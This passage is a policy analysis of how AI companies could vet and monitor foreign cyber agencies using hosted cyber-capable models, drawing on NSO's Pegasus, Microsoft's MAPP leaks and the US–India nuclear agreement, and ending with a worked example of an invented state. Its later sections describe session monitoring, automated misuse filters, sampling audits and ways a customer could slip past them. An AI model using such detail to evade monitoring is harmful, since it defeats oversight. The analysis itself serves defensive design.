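WhatsApp returned to court in June 2026 and alleged that NSO had violated the ban by creating 23 new accounts and sending malicious links. On 16 October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. WhatsApp's evidence came from a single Meta investigator, who said the accounts matched NSO's earlier behaviour but did not explain how Meta had recognised it. Hamilton called this "a calculated risk" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). She found that WhatsApp had not proved a violation, but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the ban (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against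 NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*).

Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights group, objected that requiring platforms to reveal their detection methods would teach spyware makers how to evade detection. An AI company that accused a government of misuse could face the same problem. But it would seldom need to convince a judge, because it can decide for itself to withdraw access.

People whose phones were infected with Pegasus have obtained little redress. NSO says confidentiality prevents it from telling victims what it found or whether a particular government is its customer. Amnesty International's *NSO Group’s new transparency report is “another missed opportunity”* criticised the 2021 report for ignoring how victims might obtain a remedy. The El Faro journalists asked an American court to order NSO to delete their data and name the client behind the attacks. On 30 September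 2026 a judge dismissed their case because they had not shown that it belonged in California. Their lawyers plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

American investors bought NSO in 2025 and made David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, its executive chairman. TechSpot reports that NSO's executives hope to sell to American police and intelligence agencies, and that they say they have tightened vetting and dropped clients that misused the product. In Citizen Lab's *John Scott-Railton on New NSO Group Ownership* (2025), Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at the lab, argues that Pegasus creates an "unbearable temptation for abuse". In January 2026, NSO was still lobbying to be removed from the Entity List.

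### What the Pall Mall Process asks of buyers

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to limit the misuse of commercial hacking tools, while accepting that governments may use them against crime and terrorism. In April 2025 a group of states endorsed a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, states should support victims, and those that buy such tools should set legal limits on their use, keep each operation necessary and proportionate, provide independent oversight, and examine the vendor's conduct before signing a contract.

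Under NSO's procedure the vendor judges the state, while under the code states are expected to judge both their vendors and themselves. The code has no inspectors or penalties, and Israel, which licenses Pegasus, was not among the first states to endorse it. An AI company could still use the code by asking a foreign agency whether its government has endorsed it and which body reviews the agency's hacking.

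Taking part in the process is weak evidence of good conduct. NSO used its January 2026 report to advertise its participation, and civil society groups accused spyware makers of using such diplomacy to clean up their reputations, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*.

### Microsoft's early warnings

When Microsoft releases a patch, attackers compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack unpatched machines. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has told security firms about flaws before the patches come out, so that their antivirus and firewall products can block attacks from the day of release.

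Members must supply protective products to Microsoft's customers, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and not sell attack tools. New members typically get vulnerability details one day before the patch, more trusted members about five days before, and a small group that helps test the guidance up to two weeks before. Because the details may include proof-of-concept code, Microsoft checks a firm's business and record, but it cannot see who reads the details after it sends them.

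Microsoft has publicly confirmed one leak. In 2012, attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote-desktop feature appeared online, and the flaw's discoverer recognised some of the data in it as their own. Microsoft concluded that Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese member, had breached its non-disclosure agreement, and expelled the company.

The 2021 leak is only suspected. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China had been exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software, since January. Microsoft sent members proof-of-concept code on 23 February. A much larger wave of attacks began around 28 February, two days before the patch, and some of the attackers' tools reportedly resembled Microsoft's code. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the proof-of-concept code but never publicly named one. A leak could explain the larger wave, but not the January attacks, which began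 before members received anything.

The timing of attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, was again suspicious in July 2025. A researcher had demonstrated flaws in the software at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. Dustin Childs, whose team at the security firm Trend Micro runs the contest, said Microsoft notified groups of members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft dated the first attempted attacks to 7 July, one day before it released the patch. It attributed the campaign to three groups based in China, two of them working for the state.

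Childs thought somebody had leaked the details. The attacks began before the first patch was released, so the attackers could not have learned about the flaws from it, but they might have found them independently or obtained them from somebody outside the programme. The first patch was incomplete, which helped attackers later in July, when the campaign reached more than 400 systems. Microsoft again investigated a possible leak without publicly identifying a source.

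Microsoft acted without waiting for proof of a leak. In August 2025 it confirmed that it had stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. These members now get only a written description, at the same time as the patch. Chinese firms that had leaked nothing lost their early access along with any that had, and their customers, who had no part in the attacks, may now get protection later.

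### When the recipient's own state wants the material

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that learn of a flaw in their own network products to report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours, often before a patch exists. The same rule forbids anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the reports in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and found that the ministry shares them with bodies connected to China's civilian intelligence service. This shows that defenders' reports can reach hackers, but it doesn't show that any particular reported flaw was later used in an attack.

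The 48-hour deadline applies to a product's maker, so on its face it does not oblige a Chinese antivirus firm to report a Microsoft flaw it learned about through MAPP. But such firms face other pressure to share information with the government. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, Apache's logging tool. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to assist intelligence work. The suspected Exchange leak came six months before the reporting rule took effect, so the rule cannot explain it, but the intelligence law was already in force.

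A firm under such laws could pass every check on its identity, competence and honesty and still have to hand over what it received. Anthropic listed this risk in October 2026 among its reasons for refusing access. Government agencies are routinely compelled to share information, because they take orders from ministers and may have to share flaws under a vulnerability equities process. If an AI company applied Microsoft's test by excluding every recipient whose state could demand its findings, almost no government would qualify.

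### Where the comparison with hosted models holds

| | Pegasus | Microsoft's early notices | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | Access to chosen phones | Details of a flaw, sometimes with attack code | Answers, which may include new flaws and working exploits |
| Record of use | A log that NSO opens with the customer's permission | None with Microsoft | With the supplier by default |
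| What the supplier can stop | All use, including current surveillance | Future notices | Future requests |
| What the recipient keeps | Data already copied | The details | The flaws and exploits |

A company that hosts a model can find misuse more easily than NSO, because it can usually search its logs without waiting for a complaint or asking permission. Some of the privacy settings that governments want remove much of this advantage. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing lets customers decide whether to share their prompts, much as Pegasus customers decide whether to open the audit log. OpenAI does at least receive an automatic alert, while NSO's reports describe no such alert for Pegasus.

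Cutting off a customer's access achieves less with a hosted model than with Pegasus. Spyware has to keep running to keep watching someone, so NSO's kill switch ends the surveillance. A hacking unit may need a model for only one afternoon to get an exploit that it can use for months. An AI company that acted mainly on outside complaints, as NSO does, would therefore be too slow.

A model's findings are more like the vulnerability details that Microsoft sends to MAPP members, because neither can be recalled. But Microsoft normally has a patch almost ready when it shares those details, whereas an agency may use a model to find a new flaw that nobody is working to patch.

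Outsiders would also find misuse harder to trace. Citizen Lab could link an infected phone to Pegasus because the same product left similar marks on many phones. An exploit that a model helped to write may carry no mark of the model or the customer. The supplier could compare an exploit found in an attack with its own logs, which Microsoft could not do after a suspected leak. But OpenAI normally keeps its logs for at most 30 days, so if an agency waited two months before using the exploit, the relevant logs would probably be gone.

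## The US–India nuclear agreement and access as an inducement

NSO and Microsoft asked their recipients for little more than good conduct. A supplier state could ask for more in return for access. It might promise a country's defenders a cyber-capable model for years to come if the country agreed not to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Governments have traded nuclear technology for restraint since 1968. In 2008 the United States and other suppliers also agreed to supply India's civil nuclear program, even though India was making nuclear weapons in a separate military program.

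### The bargain in Article IV

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge.

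Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IV provides for sharing civil nuclear technology, but it does not specify a quantity, a supplier or a delivery date, so a member can keep its promise not to build nuclear weapons for decades without finding anyone willing to sell it a reactor. Civil nuclear technology also brings a country closer to a bomb. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

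India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to countries like India unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India could not accept that condition and keep its weapons programme.

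In 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on a way around the rule. India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civil ones to inspection, and the United States would persuade Congress and the other suppliers to allow trade with the civil facilities. India did not have to give up any weapons, so the agreement is weak evidence that access can induce restraint, but it is the best-documented attempt to supply a state's civil sector without helping its military.

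### How India divided its reactors

India faced much the same difficulty that a dual-mission agency faces. Its weapons work had grown out of its power programme and was "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme", according to the separation plan that India's Ministry of External Affairs published, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006).

| Part of the programme | India's decision in 2006 |
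|---|---|
| 14 of 22 thermal power reactors, running or under construction | Civil, under inspection by 2014 |
| The other 8 thermal reactors | No inspection |
| Two fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they use | No inspection |
| CIRUS | Closure in 2010 |
| Three heavy-water plants | Civil, but no inspection |
| Tarapur reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel | Inspection only during certain "campaigns" |
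| Future reactors | India decides which are civil |

The plan raised the inspected share of thermal capacity from 19 to 65 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the change, because India added only eight of its own reactors to inspection. Of the other six in the total of 14, four were already under inspection and two were Russian designs that would have been inspected anyway.

India chose which nuclear facilities to open to inspection by asking whether inspection would harm its national security. It also excluded any facility in "a larger hub of strategic significance", even one that did no military work. Its government called the choice "solely an Indian determination". A cyber agency that applied the same test could keep a purely defensive team away from an AI supplier's auditors because the team shared a building with hackers.

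In *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, Robertson and Carlson identified a third group of facilities besides the military ones and the civil ones under continuous inspection. India calls this group civil but does not open it to continuous inspection. They warned that some civil facilities could add to India's stock of uninspected, weapons-usable material while complying with the rules.

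### What the inspectors and suppliers check

The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) sets out the inspections, known as safeguards. India notifies the agency that it is offering a reactor for inspection and, within four weeks, lists all the nuclear material there. It also reports each relevant import within four weeks of arrival. The agency keeps an inventory of the material and can verify the amounts.

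The obligations follow the material. If imported uranium produces plutonium in a reactor, that plutonium is also under safeguards, as is any plutonium later made from it. Any other facility comes under safeguards while it handles the material. An equivalent rule for a cyber-capable model would cover the flaw the model found, the exploit a hacker built from that flaw, and the next exploit that reused the technique.

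With the agency's consent, India can also release plutonium from safeguards by submitting at least as much plutonium of similar or better quality. The amount under safeguards does not fall, but particular batches can move between the inspected and uninspected parts of the programme. Carlson (2018), in *India's Nuclear Safeguards*, concluded that the arrangements leave an unverified "grey zone" and cannot establish that safeguarded material brings no military benefit.

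On 6 September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus to an exception that allowed its members to sell nuclear items to India for peaceful use in safeguarded civil facilities (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008). The group noted India's voluntary commitments, which included continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests and not spreading the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Members must tell each other about the main transfers they approve, and any member can call for consultations if something goes wrong.

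The Hyde Act of 2006, now part of the U.S. Code, also requires the president to maintain a system that can show who received American nuclear technology and that they used it only for peaceful, safeguarded work. An annual report to Congress must list every export licence, along with the end user, the site and any checks planned after delivery. OpenAI's announcements about NATO and the European agencies contain far less detail.

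The two countries also had to define peaceful use. In the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), they agreed that a military base could draw electricity from the public grid without the power station counting as a military facility. AI companies need a similar rule, because a patch for a common email program protects an army's computers along with everyone else's.

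### How the United States could end supply

The 123 Agreement, named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act, runs for 40 years. Either country can end it by giving a year's written notice with reasons. The two countries must then hold talks, but the one that wants to leave can stop cooperating sooner if it decides the talks have failed. It can also demand its equipment and fuel back, but must pay their market value before removing them. Whatever stays in India remains under safeguards and restricted to peaceful use after the agreement ends.

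India wanted protection against a sudden cutoff of nuclear fuel. The United States promised to support a fuel reserve that would last for the lifetime of India's reactors, and to bring in other friendly suppliers if deliveries stopped. India also reserved the right to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel ran out, without defining them. The phrase probably means withdrawing reactors from inspection and running them on Indian uranium.

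The two governments then described the agreement to their legislatures in very different terms. The Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008) compares the statements.

| Question | American officials | Indian officials |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if India tests a weapon? | The United States may stop all cooperation immediately | India keeps its right to test |
| Can supply end at once? | Yes, notice and cessation can happen together | No, cooperation "cannot be stopped abruptly" |
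| When does the fuel promise apply? | When a disruption is not India's fault | Whenever supply stops |
| How large is the fuel reserve? | It depends on price, storage and other practical matters | Enough for the reactors' lifetime |

American law requires nuclear exports to India to end if India conducts a nuclear test, although the president can waive the requirement. Exports must also generally end if an Indian person makes a significant transfer of nuclear or missile technology that breaks international guidelines. India has not tested a weapon since 1998, so neither government has had to act on its reading of the agreement. The agreement's ambiguity helped both leaders win approval at home, but similar ambiguity would be of little use to an engineer who had to decide quickly whether to cut off a foreign agency's access to an AI model.

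### Did imported fuel free uranium for weapons?

The most serious objection to the agreement was that it could help India make bombs even if India kept its terms. India could burn all the imported uranium in inspected power stations, as promised, and make plutonium for bombs from its own uranium, which those stations would otherwise have needed.

*Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) estimated how much imported uranium could add to India's production of weapons-grade plutonium. India was mining less than 300 tonnes of uranium a year but needed about 475, and it was covering the gap from a shrinking stockpile. The heavy-water reactors it planned to place under inspection would need roughly 300 tonnes a year, so importing their fuel would free about as much uranium as India mined. By running one uninspected reactor partly for weapons, India might then make 60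 to 100 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for 12 to 20 bombs at 5 kilograms each.

K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, openly recommended that India classify as many reactors as possible as civil, run them on foreign fuel and save its own uranium for weapons.

Tellis (2006), in *Atoms for War?*, replied that uranium was not what limited India's arsenal. India had reserves of about 78,000 tonnes, and all its reactors would need at most about 36,000 tonnes over their remaining lives, even if the eight uninspected ones devoted a quarter of their fuel to weapons. India was also separating only 24 to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, much less than it could. Tellis thought the uranium shortage came from slow mining and milling, which India was already fixing.

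The two sides largely agreed that India was short of uranium but disagreed about how long the shortage would last. That depended on how soon India could mine more of its own uranium, and local opposition had delayed several mines. If new mines took ten years to open, imports would relieve a real constraint for that whole time, but they would matter much less if the mines took only two.

Later estimates favour Tellis. Mian and colleagues put India's weapons-grade plutonium at about 500 kilograms in 2006, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* now puts it at about 700, with an arsenal of around 170 warheads. Mian and colleagues had feared extra production that would have added 600 to 1,000 kilograms in ten years. The evidence is inconclusive, because outsiders estimate the stock from what they know about two military reactors and could miss plutonium made elsewhere. The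 panel also attributes 9.9 tonnes of lower-grade plutonium, give or take 5.3 tonnes, to uninspected power reactors. At 8 kilograms per simple weapon, the margin of error alone would be enough for more than 600 weapons.

The larger danger may come from a reactor that India kept off the civil list. Its 500-megawatt breeder started a sustained nuclear reaction in April 2026, more than 15 years late, according to *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026). South Asian Voices (2026) reports that it could produce 140 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for 35 warheads. The agreement did not create this risk, since Mian and colleagues had expected the breeder to escape inspection with or without it. But the suppliers had let India choose which reactors to exclude, including the one best suited to expanding its arsenal.

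### Freed analysts and copied findings

Skilled staff are probably the scarce resource for a cyber agency, as uranium was in the nuclear case. A hypothetical state has 100 good specialists, of whom 70 defend networks and 30 hack. A cyber-capable model takes over much of the work of sorting reported flaws and checking patches, so the state moves 20 defenders to its hacking unit, which grows to 50. The hackers never use the model, and every prompt in the supplier's logs is defensive, so the state has kept its promise to use the model only for defense.

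Tellis's reply applies here too. A large intelligence service that can already hire the hackers it wants gains little from 20 more, but a small state that needs several years to train a specialist could gain a great deal. The supplier should therefore ask what limits the state's hacking, which a check on the account holder would not reveal. Defenders freed up by the model may also stay in defense rather than move to hacking, since most defensive teams have a backlog of flaws to fix.

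A supplier of AI has a second problem that a uranium supplier does not. Uranium in an inspected power station cannot be in a weapons reactor at the same time, so careful accounting can keep the imported material itself in civil use. But defenders who use a model to find a software flaw can share the flaw with their government's hacking unit, which then benefits even if no staff move there from defensive work.

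### What can be counted

India's 22 reactors were large, fixed and hard to hide. Inspectors could visit them, weigh the fuel and compare the results with the operator's records. Uranium from different countries looks alike, so India and the United States agreed to treat equal quantities as interchangeable for accounting. The IAEA publishes a list of safeguarded facilities, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security directs exporters to it. A company selling a pump can check whether the buyer's reactor is on the list.

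No inspector could keep a similar inventory of a cyber agency. An analyst can change missions within a day, on the same laptop. Someone can tell a hacking unit about a software flaw without leaving a shortfall in any records. The supplier can count accounts, named users and requests, but those figures cover only the use of the model, not what happens to its answers.

An agreement could verify fairly well that a state was keeping its promise not to develop frontier AI, but it could hardly verify that the state was using the supplier's model only for defence. Training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which use a great deal of power, so inspectors would have buildings to visit and chips to count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that a purely national project could still hide the start of a major training run better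 than a joint one. A state could also get around its promise by training a smaller model on the answers from the supplier's model.

### Proposals to share AI with states that accept limits

Researchers have proposed sharing the benefits of AI with countries that accept limits on developing it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international consortium for advanced AI alongside a global moratorium. States that signed would share the benefits and have some influence over the technology. The proposal relies on economic gains and greater safety to attract states even if they cannot see the consortium's internal research.

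*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would buy or build AI systems and distribute them to countries that companies serve poorly. More speculatively, the Collaborative might reduce competition between states by giving them a legitimate way to obtain powerful AI. For cyber defence, such a body could contract with an American company and share access among its members, though it would still have to vet each member's agencies.

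Few countries are likely to meet conditions for a reward that others receive without meeting them. OpenAI gave access to France's cyber agency, although the French company Mistral develops its own advanced models. The US–India agreement drew a similar complaint, because NPT members had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for civil nuclear trade, which India then obtained while keeping its weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one remedy, an international organisation that would certify countries' compliance with safety standards. To be certified, a country would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The United States would then have to restrict sales to allies that refused to join, and American companies would lose customers.

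If the United States will not exclude its allies, it could instead offer a firmer guarantee of access to a country that gives up its own AI programme. ENISA and NATO have access that someone else can withdraw, with no published promise that it will last. Such a country could reasonably ask for more security than they have.

The offer will appeal most to states with little chance of building a frontier model, since they give up the least. *International Agreements on AI Safety* likewise expects shared benefits to attract states that are not at the forefront. A promise from such a state still has some value, because training may become cheap enough for it to compete later. A state close to the frontier would want much more in return and would have more to lose if the supplier broke the agreement.

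### Reliable supply and an immediate cutoff

A state that gives up its own programme needs to know which tier of access it will get. OpenAI could honour a promise of "access" that names no tier by offering Daybreak Blue, which excludes the specialised cyber models. The state also needs access to successor models, because a guarantee for one named model would soon be of little use. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in eight months.

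The promise of access should last at least as long as the state would need to rebuild what it gave up. That could take years once its researchers have moved abroad and its data centres serve other customers, while the supplier can close an account in seconds. The state therefore needs notice before withdrawal, so that its defenders can move to another model while the first still works. ENISA lost its promised place in Glasswing because of the June 2026 directive, which gives the state good reason to insist on notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states may put more trust in conditions that earlier agreements have used successfully, and the directive would count against an American promise.

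The AI supplier needs to be able to stop misuse at once, because even a week's notice would let a hacking unit finish the exploit it was working on and collect several more. India's nuclear suppliers could accept a longer timetable because a reactor takes months to produce much plutonium. They could also ask for their fuel back, whereas an AI supplier cannot take back knowledge of a software flaw.

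Advance notice of a cutoff protects the state but prevents the supplier from stopping misuse immediately. It gives a hospital whose defenders rely on the model weeks to prepare, but any hackers who have gained access can keep using the model during that time. An immediate cutoff stops the hackers but leaves the hospital exposed, and it may have been triggered by an automated monitor that mistook a penetration test for an attack. India's protection against a cutoff was a lifetime reserve of fuel. The nearest equivalent is a copy of the model on the state's own computers, which would keep working after a dispute, but the supplier could not monitor it or switch it off.

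American officials tried to resolve the conflict by limiting their fuel promise to disruptions that were not India's fault, which excluded the consequences of a nuclear test. An AI supplier could similarly promise not to withdraw access because of a diplomatic quarrel or a shortage of servers, while keeping the right to stop misuse immediately. That would reduce the state's risk, but someone would have to decide whose fault a cutoff was. A nuclear test is hard to hide, and under the 123 Agreement a finding by the IAEA's board is a "crucial factor" in judging an alleged breach of safeguards. Evidence of misuse by a cyber agency may consist of a few ambiguous prompts that only the supplier has seen, and no international body has the authority to judge them.

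Offering access in exchange for restraint also weakens the threat to withdraw it. If the supplier cuts off a state that has given up developing frontier AI, the state can claim that the bargain is over and start training its own model, much as India hinted that it might end inspections if its fuel supply stopped. A supplier that values the restraint may therefore overlook misuse that would have led it to close an ordinary customer's account.

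## A worked example: vetting one state's cyber centre

Kestria is an invented country, and every figure about it is illustrative. It has 20 million people and is neither allied with the United States nor under American sanctions. Its National Cyber Centre employs 150 people, who protect ministries, hospitals and power companies. The centre is part of the Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency of 2,000 people that also has a 60-person unit that breaks into foreign networks. The centre and the unit share a building and report to the same director.

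The centre applies to an American AI company with tiers like Daybreak's. It wants Red-type access for all 150 staff, to look for flaws in hospital software, the power grid's controllers and the routers that ministries use. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a procedure for such an applicant, so the company must devise its own. The US government could block the grant, but suppose it raises no objection.

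### Who is applying, and who can vouch for it

Kestria's centre appears in no company register, and nobody owns it. The best substitute for a register entry is the law that created the centre, which sets out the centre's duties and powers. Kestria published the law in its official gazette, so the company can get a copy without asking the centre.

The company must also confirm that whoever filled in the form speaks for the centre. OpenAI's procedure includes an email to the contact named on the form, but that alone would not expose an impostor who gave their own address. The company therefore writes to Kestria's embassy in Washington, using contact details it found independently, and asks for a letter from the responsible minister.

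The company asks who can give the centre orders, rather than who owns it. In Kestria that is the director of the Signals Directorate, who can reassign any employee and demand any document. The director could overrule a promise signed only by the head of the centre, so the company asks the director and the minister to sign the terms too.

So far all the evidence comes from Kestria itself. Response teams in other countries have worked with the centre, and software makers know what it has told them and when, so both can say more about how it behaves. The centre says it has reported nine flaws to six makers in three years, so the company calls all six. Five have no complaints. The sixth says the centre's report included test results dated five months earlier. The centre blames a backlog, which may be true, but the delay would also have given the hackers in the same building ample time to use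 the flaw.

### Which people and which machines

The company cuts the request from 150 people to a team of 20 who review code and investigate attacks. Each member gives a name and passes an identity check. Intelligence services often keep staff names secret, so anyone the centre cannot name gets no account. The naming rule causes the centre little difficulty, because its staff who visit hospitals already use their real names there.

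Each user also gets a physical security key of the kind OpenAI requires for individual Daybreak users, with its make and model verified at registration. OpenAI has different rules for organisations, but the company applies this one to Kestria because the hackers could easily borrow a password. They could also borrow a key, so the centre puts the team's workstations in a locked room and records who enters.

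The workstations use a network with no connection to the rest of the Directorate, and the company rejects requests from any other network. Before the account opens, an outside assessor visits the building, tries to reach the model from the hacking unit's machines and confirms that the attempt fails.

Results still have to leave the room because the centre needs to warn hospitals about flaws in their systems. They go out through a single channel that records each file and its recipient. OpenAI asks Daybreak customers to name the person who will run their first task and the person who will review it. In Kestria, the reviewer works for the organisation that owns the system being tested, so someone outside the Directorate also knows what the team found.

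Staff transfers are harder to control. The company wants users to wait 12 months after their last session before joining the hacking unit. By then, software makers should have patched most of the flaws the users remember. The director objects that Kestria has few specialists and has to rotate them. The two sides settle on six months, with a quarterly count of transfers. If eight of the 20 users moved to the hacking unit within a year, the company would suspect that the team had become a way to train hackers.

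### Which systems, and with whose consent

Kestria first describes the scope as "national networks", but the company asks for a register of systems instead. Each entry names a system, its owner, the tests the owner allows, the dates, and someone to call if a test breaks something. The owner signs the entry. The centre submits 400 entries, 260 for ministry systems and 140 for systems that belong to hospitals, power companies and water companies.

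The company picks 20 entries at random and calls the owners, using numbers it has looked up itself. If the centre had invented a tenth of the consents, the sample would include at least one invented consent about 88 per cent of the time. The sample would probably miss a single false entry, such as a foreign ministry's mail server listed under a hospital's name, so the company also compares the addresses in the register with public records of who holds each block of internet addresses. The team's network then blocks connections to any address outside the register.

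The centre needs nobody else's consent to research a product in its own laboratory. The register still helps, because the company can refuse research on any product that no registered system uses. If the centre asks to study a mail server that a neighbour's foreign ministry runs but no Kestrian organisation does, its purpose is probably not defensive.

### What happens to a flaw

The contract gives the centre seven days from confirming a new flaw to report it to the software's maker. Until a patch is available, the centre may warn the owners of registered systems but not the rest of the Directorate. A longer deadline would give the hackers more time to exploit the flaw before the maker learned of it. With a much shorter one, the centre might send reports it had not checked properly. The danger continues even after a prompt report, because the maker may need two months to write a patch.

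An auditor can check this duty by comparing the confirmed flaws in the team's session records with the reports that makers have acknowledged. If the records show 60 confirmed flaws in six months and makers have acknowledged reports of 57, the centre has to explain the other three. The comparison would not catch an analyst who stopped a session at a promising crash and finished the work with a different model.

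Kestrian law complicates the application because it requires the centre to tell the director promptly about any flaw that could serve the national interest. The minister offers a letter of exemption, but a Kestrian minister cannot cancel a statute by letter. GCHQ, by contrast, could exempt outsiders' reports from its equities process because that process was its own policy. Until parliament changes the law, the company has to assume that the hackers will hear about every useful flaw the centre finds.

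### Four ways to supply the model

The hackers would learn least if the company supplied only results. Kestria would send a list of the products it depends on, and the company would run the model on them itself. It would report the flaws to the makers and tell Kestria which update to install, or which feature to switch off in the meantime. Hackers could still get some idea of where a flaw is from that advice. The company also cannot test software it has no copy of, such as the tax system Kestria's finance ministry wrote.

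A partner firm could test the tax system because its staff would work on Kestria's own networks. As in OpenAI's partner programme, only the firm would use the model. The firm would see which systems the centre wanted tested and could refuse a suspicious request. But the centre would receive the details of every flaw the firm found, and Kestria would have to let foreign consultants into its hospitals' networks.

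With Blue-type or Red-type access, the centre's own staff would use the model every day without waiting for a contractor. The two tiers differ most in attack work. In OpenAI's August test, only Red's specialised models completed most of the advanced requests.

| Form of supply | What Kestria gains | What the supplier can check | What could reach the hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | Patches and advice for common products | Every session, because it runs the model | Hints about unpatched flaws |
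| Model run by a partner firm | Tests of its own systems and a list of confirmed flaws | The scope and the sessions, through the firm | Details of those flaws |
| Blue-type access | Daily help with code review, malware and patches | Who logs in, and the sessions if the logging terms allow | Any flaw the team finds |
| Red-type access | The same help, plus attack tests and exploit development | The same, but approved and forbidden attacks look alike | Flaws and finished exploits |

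### Secrecy against monitoring

Anyone who read a month of the centre's sessions would learn which of Kestria's hospitals and ministries have the weakest security, so Kestria asks the company to keep no records of the sessions.

The company has good reason to refuse, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception to its 30-day retention rule for eligible customers, but the exception covers only Fable, not Mythos.

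One compromise is to have software read the sessions instead of people, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. The records can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop attack tools or activity from a stolen login, and sends its alerts to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the sessions.

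Anthropic designed this system with banks and other large companies, and it suits them because they want to know if a thief or an employee is misusing their account. But in Kestria, the alert could go to the director who ordered the misuse. The company would also need to receive the alert, with a user number and a time, to ask about the right session.

Kestria worries that the scanning software must decrypt the sessions to read them and might send out more than an alert. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali of OpenAI, discusses techniques that could reassure a customer. With confidential computing, a chip processes data in a sealed area that even the machine's operator cannot look into. Remote attestation lets the machine prove which program it is running. Kestria's engineers could inspect the scanning program once and then refuse to send data to a machine that ran anything else. They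 would have to inspect it again whenever the company improved its filter, and Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the difficulties.

A person has to read a session and compare it with the register to tell whether the target's owner agreed to the attack. Kestria could keep full logs on its own premises and open a sample to a joint audit. As each session passed through its servers, the company would save a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word of the text. The company would later choose sessions at random, and one auditor from each side would read them together in Kestria. A missing or altered log would not match its fingerprint. NSO needed a customer's permission to open the customer's audit log, so this contract would let the company suspend access if Kestria refused to open its logs.

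Under the joint audit, an employee of an American company still sees some of Kestria's weak points. A reviewer from a third country could read the sessions instead and tell the company only whether each one was within the rules. The two sides would have to agree on someone skilled enough to judge an exploit and independent enough to report one. They should also split the fee, since a reviewer paid only by Kestria might become lenient. If one body reviewed ten states, intelligence services would want to break into it, so each state's logs should stay in that state.

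For Kestria, the best arrangement combines automated review of every session with a third-party reviewer, who works in the centre's building and reads the flagged sessions and a random sample. This keeps Kestria's secrets from the company while giving the company a human judgment from outside the Directorate.

### How much the reviewers would catch

The 20 users, each running several agents at once, produce 100,000 sessions a year. If the reviewer reads a random 1 per cent, that is 1,000 sessions.

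Suppose ten of the 100,000 sessions are misuse. The audit has a 99 per cent chance of missing each one, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. If there are 100 misuse sessions, that chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten, the reviewer would have to read about 26,000 sessions.

An automated filter can check every session, but it raises false alarms. Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is misuse, or 100 in the year, and that the filter catches 95 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate sessions.

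| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts, or about 9 per cent, point to actual misuse, so the company could not fairly accuse a government because of one alert. But the filter helps the reviewer choose which sessions to read. Reading all 1,094 alerts, about 21 a week, would uncover 95 misuse sessions, whereas reading 1,000 sessions at random would uncover one on average.

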